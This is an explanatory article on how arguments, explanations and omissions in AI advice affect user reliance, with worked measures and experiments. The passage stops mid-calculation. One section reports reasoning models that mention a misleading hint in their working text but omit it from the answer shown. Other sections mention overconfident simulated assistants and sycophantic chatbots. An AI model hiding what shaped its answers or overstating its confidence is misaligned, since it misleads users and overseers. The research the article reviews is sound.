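# How arguments, explanations and missing information in AI advice affect user reliance

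## What AI advice contains and what it means to rely on it

AI advice is a recommendation from an artificial intelligence system that a person can accept, change or reject. Doctors receive suggested diagnoses, lenders receive suggested loan decisions, and chatbot users ask for advice about jobs, friendships and money. Researchers study how often people follow the advice and whether they follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Framing can affect either outcome. It includes how the system presents a recommendation and what information accompanies it or is missing, while the recommendation itself stays the same.

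Suppose a person with $10,000 to invest for twenty years asks a chatbot which savings fund to buy. The chatbot can give a bare recommendation, which only names a fund. It can add a supporting argument, which gives reasons to think the recommendation is right: the fund spreads money over 1,500 companies, it lost less than most in recent downturns, and its charge of 1.5% a year is high but worth paying. It can instead describe how it chose the fund: it compared forty funds on ten years of returns and gave extra weight to small losses. Or it can give the same supporting argument but leave out the charge.

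That omission could easily matter more than everything else in the answer. If the fund grows by 5% a year before charges, $10,000 becomes about $19,900 after twenty years with an annual charge of 1.5%, and about $25,500 with a charge of 0.2%. Every sentence in the last version is true. Misleading someone in this way, with true statements, is called paltering.

### The parts of advice

In older research, "advice" mostly meant a recommendation to choose one option. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, widened the term to include recommendations against an option, information about the alternatives, and guidance on how to decide. In their two studies, people often preferred information about the alternatives. Under this definition, a table of forty funds with their charges would count as advice, though it contains no recommendation.

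A chatbot's answer usually contains a recommendation, an argument for it, an account of the method, a source (who or what is advising) and sometimes a stated confidence. Experimenters can vary these parts separately. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, took two of ChatGPT's answers to a moral dilemma and deleted the sentences that argued for the recommendation, leaving the recommendation itself unchanged. They attributed the same text to ChatGPT for some readers and to an unnamed "moral advisor" for others.

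The same recommendation can also rest on different reasons, and the same reason can support different recommendations. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues describe a parent choosing between a promotion and time with the children. An adviser can recommend family time because being present is a way of caring for the children, or because declining now leaves the parent free to take a bigger offer later. Care for the children can also be a reason to recommend the promotion, since the money will support them. A parent who values family above career may therefore agree with the recommendation but reject the reason, or the reverse.

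Stated confidence is another separate component of AI advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built two simulated assistants that showed a percentage beside each answer. One assistant's percentages matched how often it was right, while the other's were generally higher than its accuracy. A user who saw "85%" beside a single answer could not tell from the screen which assistant had produced it.

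### Why an argument is not an account of the method

Researchers and designers use the word "explanation" both for an account of why a recommendation is right and for an account of how the system reached it. The argument about the savings fund is the first kind, and the user can check it against the fund's own documents. Krügel and colleagues point out that reasons let people see whether they agree with advice before they follow it. But a user can rightly find the argument convincing and still not know how the chatbot chooses funds, because the argument contains no information about the chatbot. If the chatbot had picked the fund because its name came first in a list, or because the fund's provider had paid for the placement, the fund would still include the same 1,500 companies and the argument would be just as good.

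Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of account because a chatbot writes both in the same fluent prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing or humanlike it appears, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. They doubt that language models explain their own answers faithfully. A model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to a record of what produced the answer, and asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may convince a patient when a doctor would spot the flaw.

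The reasons a model shows to users can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer. Young gave them multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of these cases, the working text mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. The share of cases in which only the working text mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), found keywords for the hint in about 87.5% of working texts but only 28.6% of visible answers. Keyword counts are imprecise, since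 a model can refer to a professor's opinion without using any of the listed words, but paraphrase alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 59 points.

Such explanations can still be useful evidence about the system. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. According to the paper's title, models' explanations of themselves do help. Both results can hold, because an explanation may omit one influence on one question and still carry information about the general pattern. In the fund example, if the chatbot really gave extra weight to small losses, a user should be able to predict that it would switch to another fund whose losses were smaller.

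A faithful explanation can also describe a bad method. If a chatbot truthfully reports that it ranked the funds on last year's returns alone, the user has a good reason to ignore its advice. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people evaluate a model's explanation of itself as an argument, rather than treat it as a report of what happened inside the model. This seems the safer default for someone choosing a fund.

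### What an adviser can withhold

The missing charge is a withheld fact. If the chatbot says it has no current figure for the charge, this is an announced gap, and the user can look the figure up. A silent omission, where the chatbot gives no sign that anything is missing, leaves the user with no particular reason to look.

AI advice can also leave out how accurate the system is. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that a person deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs a prior belief about how often the system is right. Someone who starts with a false belief about this will still decide badly, even if they weigh each case carefully. One possible remedy is to publish the system's accuracy on cases held out from its training. The system's stated confidence is not a substitute because it can be too high, as it was for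 the assistant in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments.

The adviser's aim may be hidden too. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of financial advisers who recommend the products that pay them the largest bonus. Whoever designs such an adviser wants customers to accept its advice and has no interest in helping them tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people now often build AI advisers to serve the decision-maker's own goals. This is plausible when a hospital commissions a diagnostic tool for its doctors, but less so when a company that sells investment funds also runs the chatbot that advises its customers.

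Finally, the system can abstain, which means withholding the recommendation itself. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models an adviser that either gives a recommendation with its confidence or gives none, so that the person's own decision stands. A system that abstains can still provide other information. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest restricting a medical model to presenting the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, with the doctor left to choose among them. This is similar to the information about alternatives that Dalal and Bonaccio's participants often preferred.

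### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far a person's decision follows the advice. Either can occur without the other. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, one customer distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best choice available. Another customer trusts the adviser in general but rejects one particular suggestion.

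In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system in a trust questionnaire correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Whether following was a good idea depends on the advice, which gives four possible outcomes:

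| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Discrimination is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. For example, suppose a system gives 100 recommendations on questions with two possible answers, and 80 are right. Ana follows 76 of the right ones (95%) and 18 of the wrong ones (90%), so her discrimination is 5 percentage points. Ben follows 60 of the right ones (75%) and 5 of the wrong ones (25%), so his is 50 points. Ben is far better at telling right advice from wrong, but he ends with 75 correct answers and Ana with 78. Someone who followed every recommendation would have 80.

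This is why some researchers object to the labels in the table. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance, agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the literature has not defined the term well. Guo and colleagues instead say that a person over-relies only by following the system more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. If nobody could have spotted the 20 errors, and unaided people do worse than the system, then following it every time is rational, even though that means accepting those errors. The table classifies single decisions, while Guo and colleagues' definition judges a person's overall policy, so a study can find a lot of over-reliance by the table's labels and none by their definition.

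Greater trust in AI advice does not by itself make people better at telling right advice from wrong. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of a simulated assistant's wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust in it, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

### Two hard cases for the definitions

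Most experiments in this field use a judge-adviser design. A person makes a judgment, receives advice, and then judges again, so the experimenter can see what the advice changed. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI and found that 20 used this kind of sequence.

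The first judgment is needed to identify cases where the person already agreed with the advice. If the investor had settled on the fund before the chatbot recommended it, the final choice matches the advice, but the advice may have had no effect. Ten of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which would count this as appropriate reliance if the fund was a good choice and as over-reliance if it was a bad one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they don't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. They add that it matters ethically whether the advice led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. Guo and colleagues likewise define reliance only where the person and the system disagree.

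Leaving these cases out hides the effects that agreement can have even when it changes no choice. An investor who hears that the chatbot agrees may stop looking and never find the charge. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement with an AI system's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. An experimenter can't remove the confirmation simply by hiding it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes an experiment that showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's first choice, after a trial with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the advice matched. Participants learned the rule and could then infer that the model agreed whenever no advice appeared.

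The other difficulty is that some decisions have no right answer. Krügel and colleagues asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Over-reliance, under-reliance and discrimination can't be defined here, because each depends on a correct answer. Influence can still be measured by giving different people opposite advice and comparing their judgments. Among people who read ChatGPT's recommendation with its argument, 70% thought pushing the stranger was right when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it. The 43-point difference shows that the advice influenced people's judgments, but not that they were wrong to be influenced.

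Park and colleagues had no correct answers to check the recommendations against, so they measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and classed each recommendation by whether it fitted the value that the person ranked higher. This is a weaker standard than correctness, and they acknowledge that one value can motivate different actions.

Many ordinary decisions involve both checkable facts and personal preferences, which places them between a trolley problem and an exam question. When someone chooses a savings fund, for example, the fund's charge is a fact, and advice that misstates it is wrong. How much risk to accept for a higher return is up to the investor. Even the result twenty years later will not settle whether the recommendation was right, since a careless choice can turn out better than a sensible one.

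## How reliance is measured and what it is compared with

Most experimenters avoid uncertainty about the right answer by choosing tasks whose answers they already know, such as exam questions or hotel reviews known to be fake. Others don't use a right answer and record only how much the advice changed people's judgments.

### Measures for numbers and for choices

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

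weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a company has 40 employees, reads advice that it has 60, and settles on 55. The person moved 15 of the 20 between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero. It also gives odd results when the two are close. For example, a person who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 3. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone goes halfway or from one in which half the people adopt the advice and half ignore it. Finally, the formula does not include the true answer, so a higher weight of advice is not always better, even when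 the advice is closer to the truth than most people's guesses. If the company really has 50 employees, moving from 40 to 55 after advice of 60 halved the person's error, but adopting the advice in full would have left the error at 10.

Reliance needs other measures when the user is making a choice. Suppose Carla judges 100 news claims as true or false, sees an AI system's verdict on each, and judges again. She gets 60 right at first, and the system gets 80 right. She keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with her.

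| | Carla's first answer is right | Carla's first answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 50 claims, all kept | 30 claims, switches on 22 |
| **Advice is wrong** | 10 claims, switches on 4 | 10 claims, all kept |

A user's switching rate is the share of her disagreements with the system in which she changes to its answer. If they disagree on 40 claims and she switches on 26, the rate is 26 ÷ 40 = 65%. This measures the system's influence, but it doesn't show whether she switched on the right claims. Raees and Papangelis's review therefore excluded studies that measured only switching, agreement with the AI or accuracy.

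Acceptance rates take the quality of the advice into account:

acceptance of right advice = right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations = 72 ÷ 80 = 90%

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

Carla's discrimination is the difference, 20 percentage points. But 60 of the 86 recommendations that she "followed" matched what she already thought. Schemmer and colleagues removed these cases by defining two further measures, which count only disagreements where either the person or the system was right:

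relative AI reliance = switches to a right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right = 22 ÷ 30 = 73%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. The two figures add up to about 100% in each case, so only a sum above 100% is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad. Carla's sum is 133%. The extra 33 points are her discrimination on disagreements alone, where she accepted 73% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

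The same 100 decisions therefore give a discrimination of 20 or 33 points, depending on whether the researcher counts the claims on which Carla and the system agreed from the start. Both ways of counting are valid, but a reader comparing two experiments has to check which one each experiment used.

Both figures also rest on few cases. The system was wrong only 20 times, and if each claim counts as an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about −1 to 41. Over-reliance on a good AI system is hard to measure because the system makes few errors. Experimenters can recruit more people or show unusually many errors, but showing more errors changes the task.

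### Why accuracy alone cannot show better judgment

Many experiments report a simpler result, the share of final decisions that were right. On a task with two options, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to the right answer, so

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × acceptance of right advice) + (share of advice that is wrong × rejection of wrong advice)

Suppose that people who see a bare recommendation follow right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. The experimenter then adds an explanation, and it makes people 10 points more likely to follow either kind. They now follow right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. Discrimination was 20 points and is still 20 points, so the explanation made people more compliant and no better at judging. What happens to accuracy depends on the system:

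| AI is right in | Accuracy, bare recommendation | Accuracy with explanation | Discrimination in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 60% | 66% | 20 points |
| 50% of cases | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| 30% of cases | 60% | 56% | 20 points |

In the top row, for example, accuracy with the explanation is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. Even if people reacted to the explanation identically in two laboratories, the one with a good system could report that explanations improve decisions, while the one with a poor system could report that they make decisions worse.

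Reporting only accuracy can also make a useful explanation look harmful. In the earlier example, Ben told right advice from wrong far better than Ana but gave 75 correct answers to her 78. An explanation that made people like Ana behave like Ben would therefore improve their judgment of the advice but lower their accuracy.

Accuracy still matters to whoever deploys the system. A hospital whose diagnostic tool is right in 80% of cases would welcome the 6-point gain in accuracy in the top row. But it could gain 20 points by having its doctors always follow the tool. The gain would also disappear if the tool became less reliable, such as on a new group of patients, because the doctors would be no better at noticing.

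Discrimination is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how often people follow the advice overall. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and a person follows 90, at least 10 of those 90 must be wrong. The person therefore follows at least half of the wrong advice, however good their judgment is, and the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they follow can't exceed 50 percentage points. A small gap can mean that someone is bad at spotting errors or that they have mostly stopped looking for them.

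### Splitting lost performance into two parts

Guo and colleagues compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. The ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right on similar cases, and chooses accordingly.

Take a loan officer who disagrees with an AI system on 100 applications, each of which the applicant will either repay or not. Fifty applicants are salaried, and for them the system is right 90% of the time. The other fifty are self-employed, and for them it is right only 30% of the time. The framework then needs four scores:

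- The rational baseline is the better of always following the system and never following it. Always following gives 45 + 15 = 60 right decisions and never following gives 40, so the baseline is 60.
- The rational benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who follows the system for the salaried applicants and the officer for the rest. That gives 45 + 35 = 80.
- The officer follows the system for 45 of the salaried and 25 of the self-employed applicants, with no further knack for picking cases within each group. On average this gives 41 + 25 = 66.
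- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the system as often as the officer did, 70 times. Such a person would follow it for all 50 salaried applicants and 20 of the self-employed, which gives 45 + 27 = 72.

The benchmark is 20 decisions above the baseline, and this distance serves as the unit for the two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ 20 = (80 − 72) ÷ 20 = 0.4

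discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ 20 = (72 − 66) ÷ 20 = 0.3

The officer lost 8 decisions by following the system too often and another 6 by following it on the wrong applications. A warning to rely on the system less could recover some of the 8, but recovering the other 6 would require helping the officer tell the two groups of applicants apart.

Measuring losses in decisions or money also prevents false alarms about over-reliance. If the officer and the system were equally good on every application, it would make no difference how often the officer followed the system, but a measure based only on that rate could still indicate severe over-reliance.

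Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way, including one by Bansal and colleagues. That experiment gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Explanations raised performance when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, with no significant improvement overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the system more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, meaning that people accepted the system's answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations could be designed to show where a system is likely to succeed or fail. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature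 of a case contributed to the output, describe the system's decision rule instead.

Guo and colleagues point out that, in this framework, an explanation derived from the case and the recommendation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because they already have both. At best, it helps real people get closer to the benchmark. This fits a heatmap that highlights words in a text the person can already read. It fits a modern chatbot less well, because its argument may include facts the person did not have, such as a savings fund's annual charge.

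There are two other reasons to treat the exact sizes of the losses with caution. First, every LSAT question is different, so nobody can count how often the system is right on a given one. The main analysis therefore calculated the benchmark from the observed outcomes, which credits the ideal decision-maker with more foresight than anyone could have. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which errs in the other direction, and reached the same conclusions. Second, the ideal decision-maker must choose between two given answers, but on a question with four options, a reader might learn from an explanation that both were wrong and choose a third.

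### What each comparison can show

The measured effect of framing depends on the comparison, which can decide whether an explanation appears to help. Suppose people get 60% of cases right on their own, 68% with a bare AI recommendation, 71% when a meaningless text as long as the explanation accompanies the recommendation, and 72% when the real explanation does. The AI system alone gets 80% right. People with the explanation then score 12 points higher than people working alone, 4 points higher than those with the bare recommendation, and 1 point higher than those with the meaningless text, but 8 points lower than the AI system alone.

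A comparison with no AI measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the explanation. Of the 12 points, 8 come from the recommendation alone. Researchers can separate the two effects further by giving the explanation without the recommendation. Lai and Tan did this in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, another of the three that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Some participants saw only highlighted words or similar examples and had to draw their own conclusion.

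The natural way to measure what an argument or explanation adds is to compare advice that includes it with a bare recommendation. This is also the comparison that matters most to a designer deciding whether to include it. But the comparison can't show why reliance differs, because an answer with three paragraphs of reasons differs from a one-line answer in content, length, how long people spend on it and how much effort appears to have gone into it.

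A placebo text of equal length holds most of these constant. Lai and Tan also used a placebo of this kind, a heatmap that highlighted words at random. They ranked it above the bare recommendation and below the real heatmap, both on performance and on acceptance of the advice. But a good placebo is hard to construct. Random highlighting may do harm by drawing attention to irrelevant words, and a text that gives no reasons may seem evasive. If a real explanation does better than a flawed placebo, part of the difference may be due to the placebo's flaws.

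The AI alone is a stricter standard, and people working with AI often fail to meet it. Guo and colleagues cite eight studies in which people working with an AI system did worse than the system by itself. Researchers use the term complementary performance for cases where people and AI together beat both the people alone and the AI alone. Some experiments leave almost no room for improvement over the AI alone. In Lai and Tan's task, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, and always following the system beat nearly every observed result. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the system more often will raise accuracy, even a bad explanation. Lai and Tan got their best results by telling people how accurate the system was. The reanalysis found that this condition had less discrimination loss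 than the condition with the real heatmap, but about the same reliance loss.

When there is no right answer, as in the trolley experiment, the main option is to give two groups opposite advice and compare their answers. Participants don't have to answer before seeing the advice, because random assignment spreads the people who would have agreed anyway evenly across the two groups. The difference between the groups combines the effects of both pieces of advice, and only a third group without advice can separate them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) included such a group in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. A chatbot that promoted the better of two index funds raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

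### First answers, repeated trials and pay

In the judge-adviser design, participants answer once before seeing the advice, because the weight of advice, the switching rate and Schemmer and colleagues' two measures all require a first answer. But answering first may change how people respond to the advice. They may defend an answer they have put on record, or they may have thought harder about the case than they would have with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Outside the laboratory, people often ask the chatbot first, but only four of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed the advice together with the question.

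Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to estimate whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the defendant's profile, while others predicted before seeing it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. But Guo and colleagues found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups, so equal accuracy did not mean that both had used the available information equally well, and they suggest reconsidering the finding. A compromise is to have people judge all the cases alone and then judge them again with advice. This puts some time between the two answers, though people may remember their first one.

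The form of answer a study collects can matter as much as when it collects it. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. When Guo and colleagues scored these answers, people with AI advice did better than people alone on the probabilities but about the same on the yes-or-no predictions. With only the yes-or-no predictions, researchers could have concluded that the advice did not help.

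Researchers must also choose whether each participant makes many decisions or only one. If 200 people judge 20 defendants each, the experiment yields 4,000 decisions, and researchers can estimate how well each person tells right advice from wrong. An analysis that treats the decisions as 4,000 independent observations will overstate its precision, because they come from only 200 people. Over many trials, people also learn about the adviser. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, so reliance in the twentieth trial may differ from reliance in the first, especially if participants learn the right answer each time. A single-decision experiment more closely resembles asking a chatbot about a job offer, where a person makes one decision and may never find out whether the advice was good. However, it can compare right and wrong advice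 only between groups of people.

Some advisers in these experiments are real AI systems, and others are simulated, with researchers writing the recommendations. Raees and Papangelis count 15 studies with a real system and 7 with a simulated one. Simulation solves the shortage of errors in Carla's example, since the experimenter can make half of the advice wrong. The experimenter can also give right and wrong answers equally good arguments. But people who see wrong advice half the time may become more suspicious than users of a good system would, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. With a real system, weak arguments often accompany wrong answers, and the experimenter can't vary one without the other. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited novices and only two recruited people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

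Finally, some experimenters pay for right answers. Checking an explanation takes effort, and unpaid participants may accept advice just to finish sooner, which would look like over-reliance. Guo and colleagues list better incentives as a possible remedy when people know how accurate a system is but still choose badly. The payment is often too small to give people much reason to check. In a hypothetical experiment that Guo and colleagues describe, participants earn 50 cents for each right answer over 20 trials. Someone who raised their accuracy from 60% to 70% by studying every explanation would earn one extra dollar. A doctor with a patient, or an investor with $10,000, has far more reason to check. When a question has no right answer, as in a moral dilemma, experimenters can only attach real consequences to the choice, for example by having people give away actual money.

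### Stated preference and behaviour in the City St George's experiments

Three investment experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, used real money to test whether people who say they prefer human advisers also resist advice from AI. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Russian for "Do you hate neural networks?") that more than 1,250 people took part and that most said they would rather get financial advice from a human. Participants then studied an investment, chose a provisional amount, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. In all three experiments, people moved about as far toward the AI's advice as toward the human's. In one experiment that also measured trust, people with less trust in AI were more likely to want a human adviser, but AI advice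 influenced them no less.

An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), describes two experiments with this design in more detail, probably the first two of the three. One tested 138 people over 32 rounds and the other tested 578 people over 26 rounds. The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that people moved a little less than halfway toward the advice on average. Participants also rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one). The average was 56.78, a slight preference for a human.

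The finding is less surprising given that most participants had no strong aversion to AI that could have shown up in their behaviour. Stated preference was a poor guide to behaviour on average, but participants who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers did take more advice from the kind they preferred. The abstract of *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, which covers 716 people, also includes this exception. People's stated intention to take an adviser's advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did.

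Musso and Kappes offer a plausible reason why people who prefer human advisers might still take an AI's advice. Stating a preference involves comparing two advisers, whereas taking advice involves only the adviser at hand. People can rank a human above an AI and still think that both know more about investing than they do themselves. According to Antipov, the psychologists add that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation.

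The experiments did not test how accurate or profitable the recommendations were, so they can't show whether people were right to rely on them. A weight of 0.43 on the advice could be too high or too low, and it is unknown whether people relied more on good recommendations than on bad ones. Comparing two advisers also doesn't show how much of the change in people's investments the advice caused. Some people might have changed their investment on second thoughts anyway, and measuring this would require a group that answered twice without advice.

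Another experiment from 2026 shows why a no-advice group matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided about a real donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, the reverse of the attitudes at City St George's, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Without the no-advice group, equal donations could have meant that both advisers were equally persuasive. Including it makes it more likely that neither had much effect, although advisers could also have pushed some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the overall pattern unchanged.

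*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, also found a difference between trust and influence. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. However, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluated advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it. It found a strong advantage for human advice among those who had to decide.

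Part of the disagreement may come from who chooses the adviser. Musso and Kappes assigned advisers at random, so even people who disliked AI received its recommendations. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts chatbots can choose not to ask one. Preference could therefore have a large effect on which advice people get, even if it has little effect on how they use the advice they read.

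## Advice with and without arguments when there is no single right answer

In the trolley experiment of Krügel and colleagues, including an argument with the moral advice made no detectable difference. One might expect an argument to matter a great deal, because a person who asks for moral advice can't check the recommendation against a known answer but can judge the reasons for it.

### The trolley experiment

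Krügel and colleagues ran the experiment online in May 2023 and analysed the answers of 1,269 people. Each person first read a transcript in which someone asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply favoured or opposed the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or a moral adviser, which gave eight conditions. Participants then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people.

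ChatGPT generated both replies in December 2022, soon after its release, when it gave contradictory answers to almost the same question. Its answers later began to identify the dilemma and stopped favouring either side. This change matters little for the experiment, which tested what an argument adds to a recommendation.

The table shows the share of people who thought that pushing the stranger was right:

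| Source and form of the advice | Advice favoured pushing | Advice opposed pushing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, bare | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, bare | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a large effect in every row, and adding an argument did not detectably increase it. ChatGPT's bare recommendation moved people slightly more than its argued one, but none of the differences between argued and bare advice was statistically significant. The results with an argument closely match those of the team's earlier experiment, published in 2023, in which 63% approved of pushing when ChatGPT advised it and 25% when ChatGPT advised against it, compared with 72% and 17% for a moral adviser.

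After giving their judgment, participants rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of the adviser from 0 to 6. The argument made the advice seem more plausible, raising its score from 3.29 to 3.95 for ChatGPT and from 3.12 to 3.76 for the moral adviser. Participants thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.28 against 2.91). Yet they followed advice with an argument no more than advice without one, and they followed ChatGPT about as much as the moral adviser.

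People who followed the advice gave ChatGPT less authority than the moral adviser, as everyone else did, but they found ChatGPT's advice more plausible, even though both advisers' advice was the same. With the argument, the plausibility scores were 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the moral adviser. Without it, they were 3.49 and 3.13.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any recommendation that settles a moral dilemma because it relieves the distress of choosing between two bad outcomes, and that they find reasons for following it afterwards. People who followed the moral adviser could cite the adviser's authority. Those who followed ChatGPT had no such authority to cite, so they rated the advice itself as more plausible.

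### Relief from a dilemma as an explanation

The strongest evidence for this account is that the argument raised plausibility ratings by about two thirds of a point but did not make people more likely to follow the advice. People were randomly assigned to see the argument or not, so the comparison is fair. It suggests that people followed the advice for reasons other than its plausibility.

The ratings from followers are weaker evidence that people came up with their reasons afterwards. Krügel and colleagues reject the alternative, that people followed ChatGPT's advice because they already found it more plausible, on the grounds that random assignment should have made the groups alike. But random assignment made only the full groups alike, and the followers are just part of each group. If people follow a moral adviser on authority alone but follow a chatbot only when its advice also seems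 plausible, the chatbot's followers would give higher plausibility ratings even without justifying their choice afterwards.

A rough estimate from the averages for everyone and for followers is that people who rejected the moral adviser's argued advice rated its plausibility at about 3.6, close to the 3.79 from those who followed it. Those who rejected ChatGPT's argued advice rated it only about 3, compared with 4.31 from its followers. Plausibility ratings were therefore much more closely related to following the advice when it came from ChatGPT. People may have judged the chatbot's advice on its merits before deciding, or they may have justified their decision afterwards by how good the advice was. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations because they were collected after the judgment.

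The paper also doesn't report how distressing or difficult people found the choice. If people follow advice for relief from a hard choice, they should follow it less when the moral question is easy or when they already hold a firm view. An experiment with a single dilemma can't test either prediction.

The study also had no group without advice, so we don't know how many participants would have approved of pushing the stranger on their own. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people opposed it. If 30% of their own participants would have approved without advice, ChatGPT's argued advice raised approval by 40 points when it favoured pushing and lowered it by only 3 when it opposed pushing. That would suggest that participants took the advice more as permission to do something most people hesitate to endorse than as relief from a dilemma, which either recommendation should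 provide. If 50% would have approved, the two effects would be nearly equal.

The argument may also have added nothing for the simpler reason that participants already knew it. The case for pushing is that five lives count for more than one, and those numbers are in the dilemma. The case against is that killing an innocent person is wrong, which most participants probably already believed. A recommendation alone may have been enough to bring the argument to mind. If so, arguments could still matter a great deal when they contain something new to the reader.

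### How large an effect the trolley experiment could have missed

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The size of the groups gives an idea of what the experiment could have missed. ChatGPT favoured pushing for 346 people, or about 173 with the argument and 173 without it. Approval was 70% and 77%, so the argument changed it by −7 percentage points:

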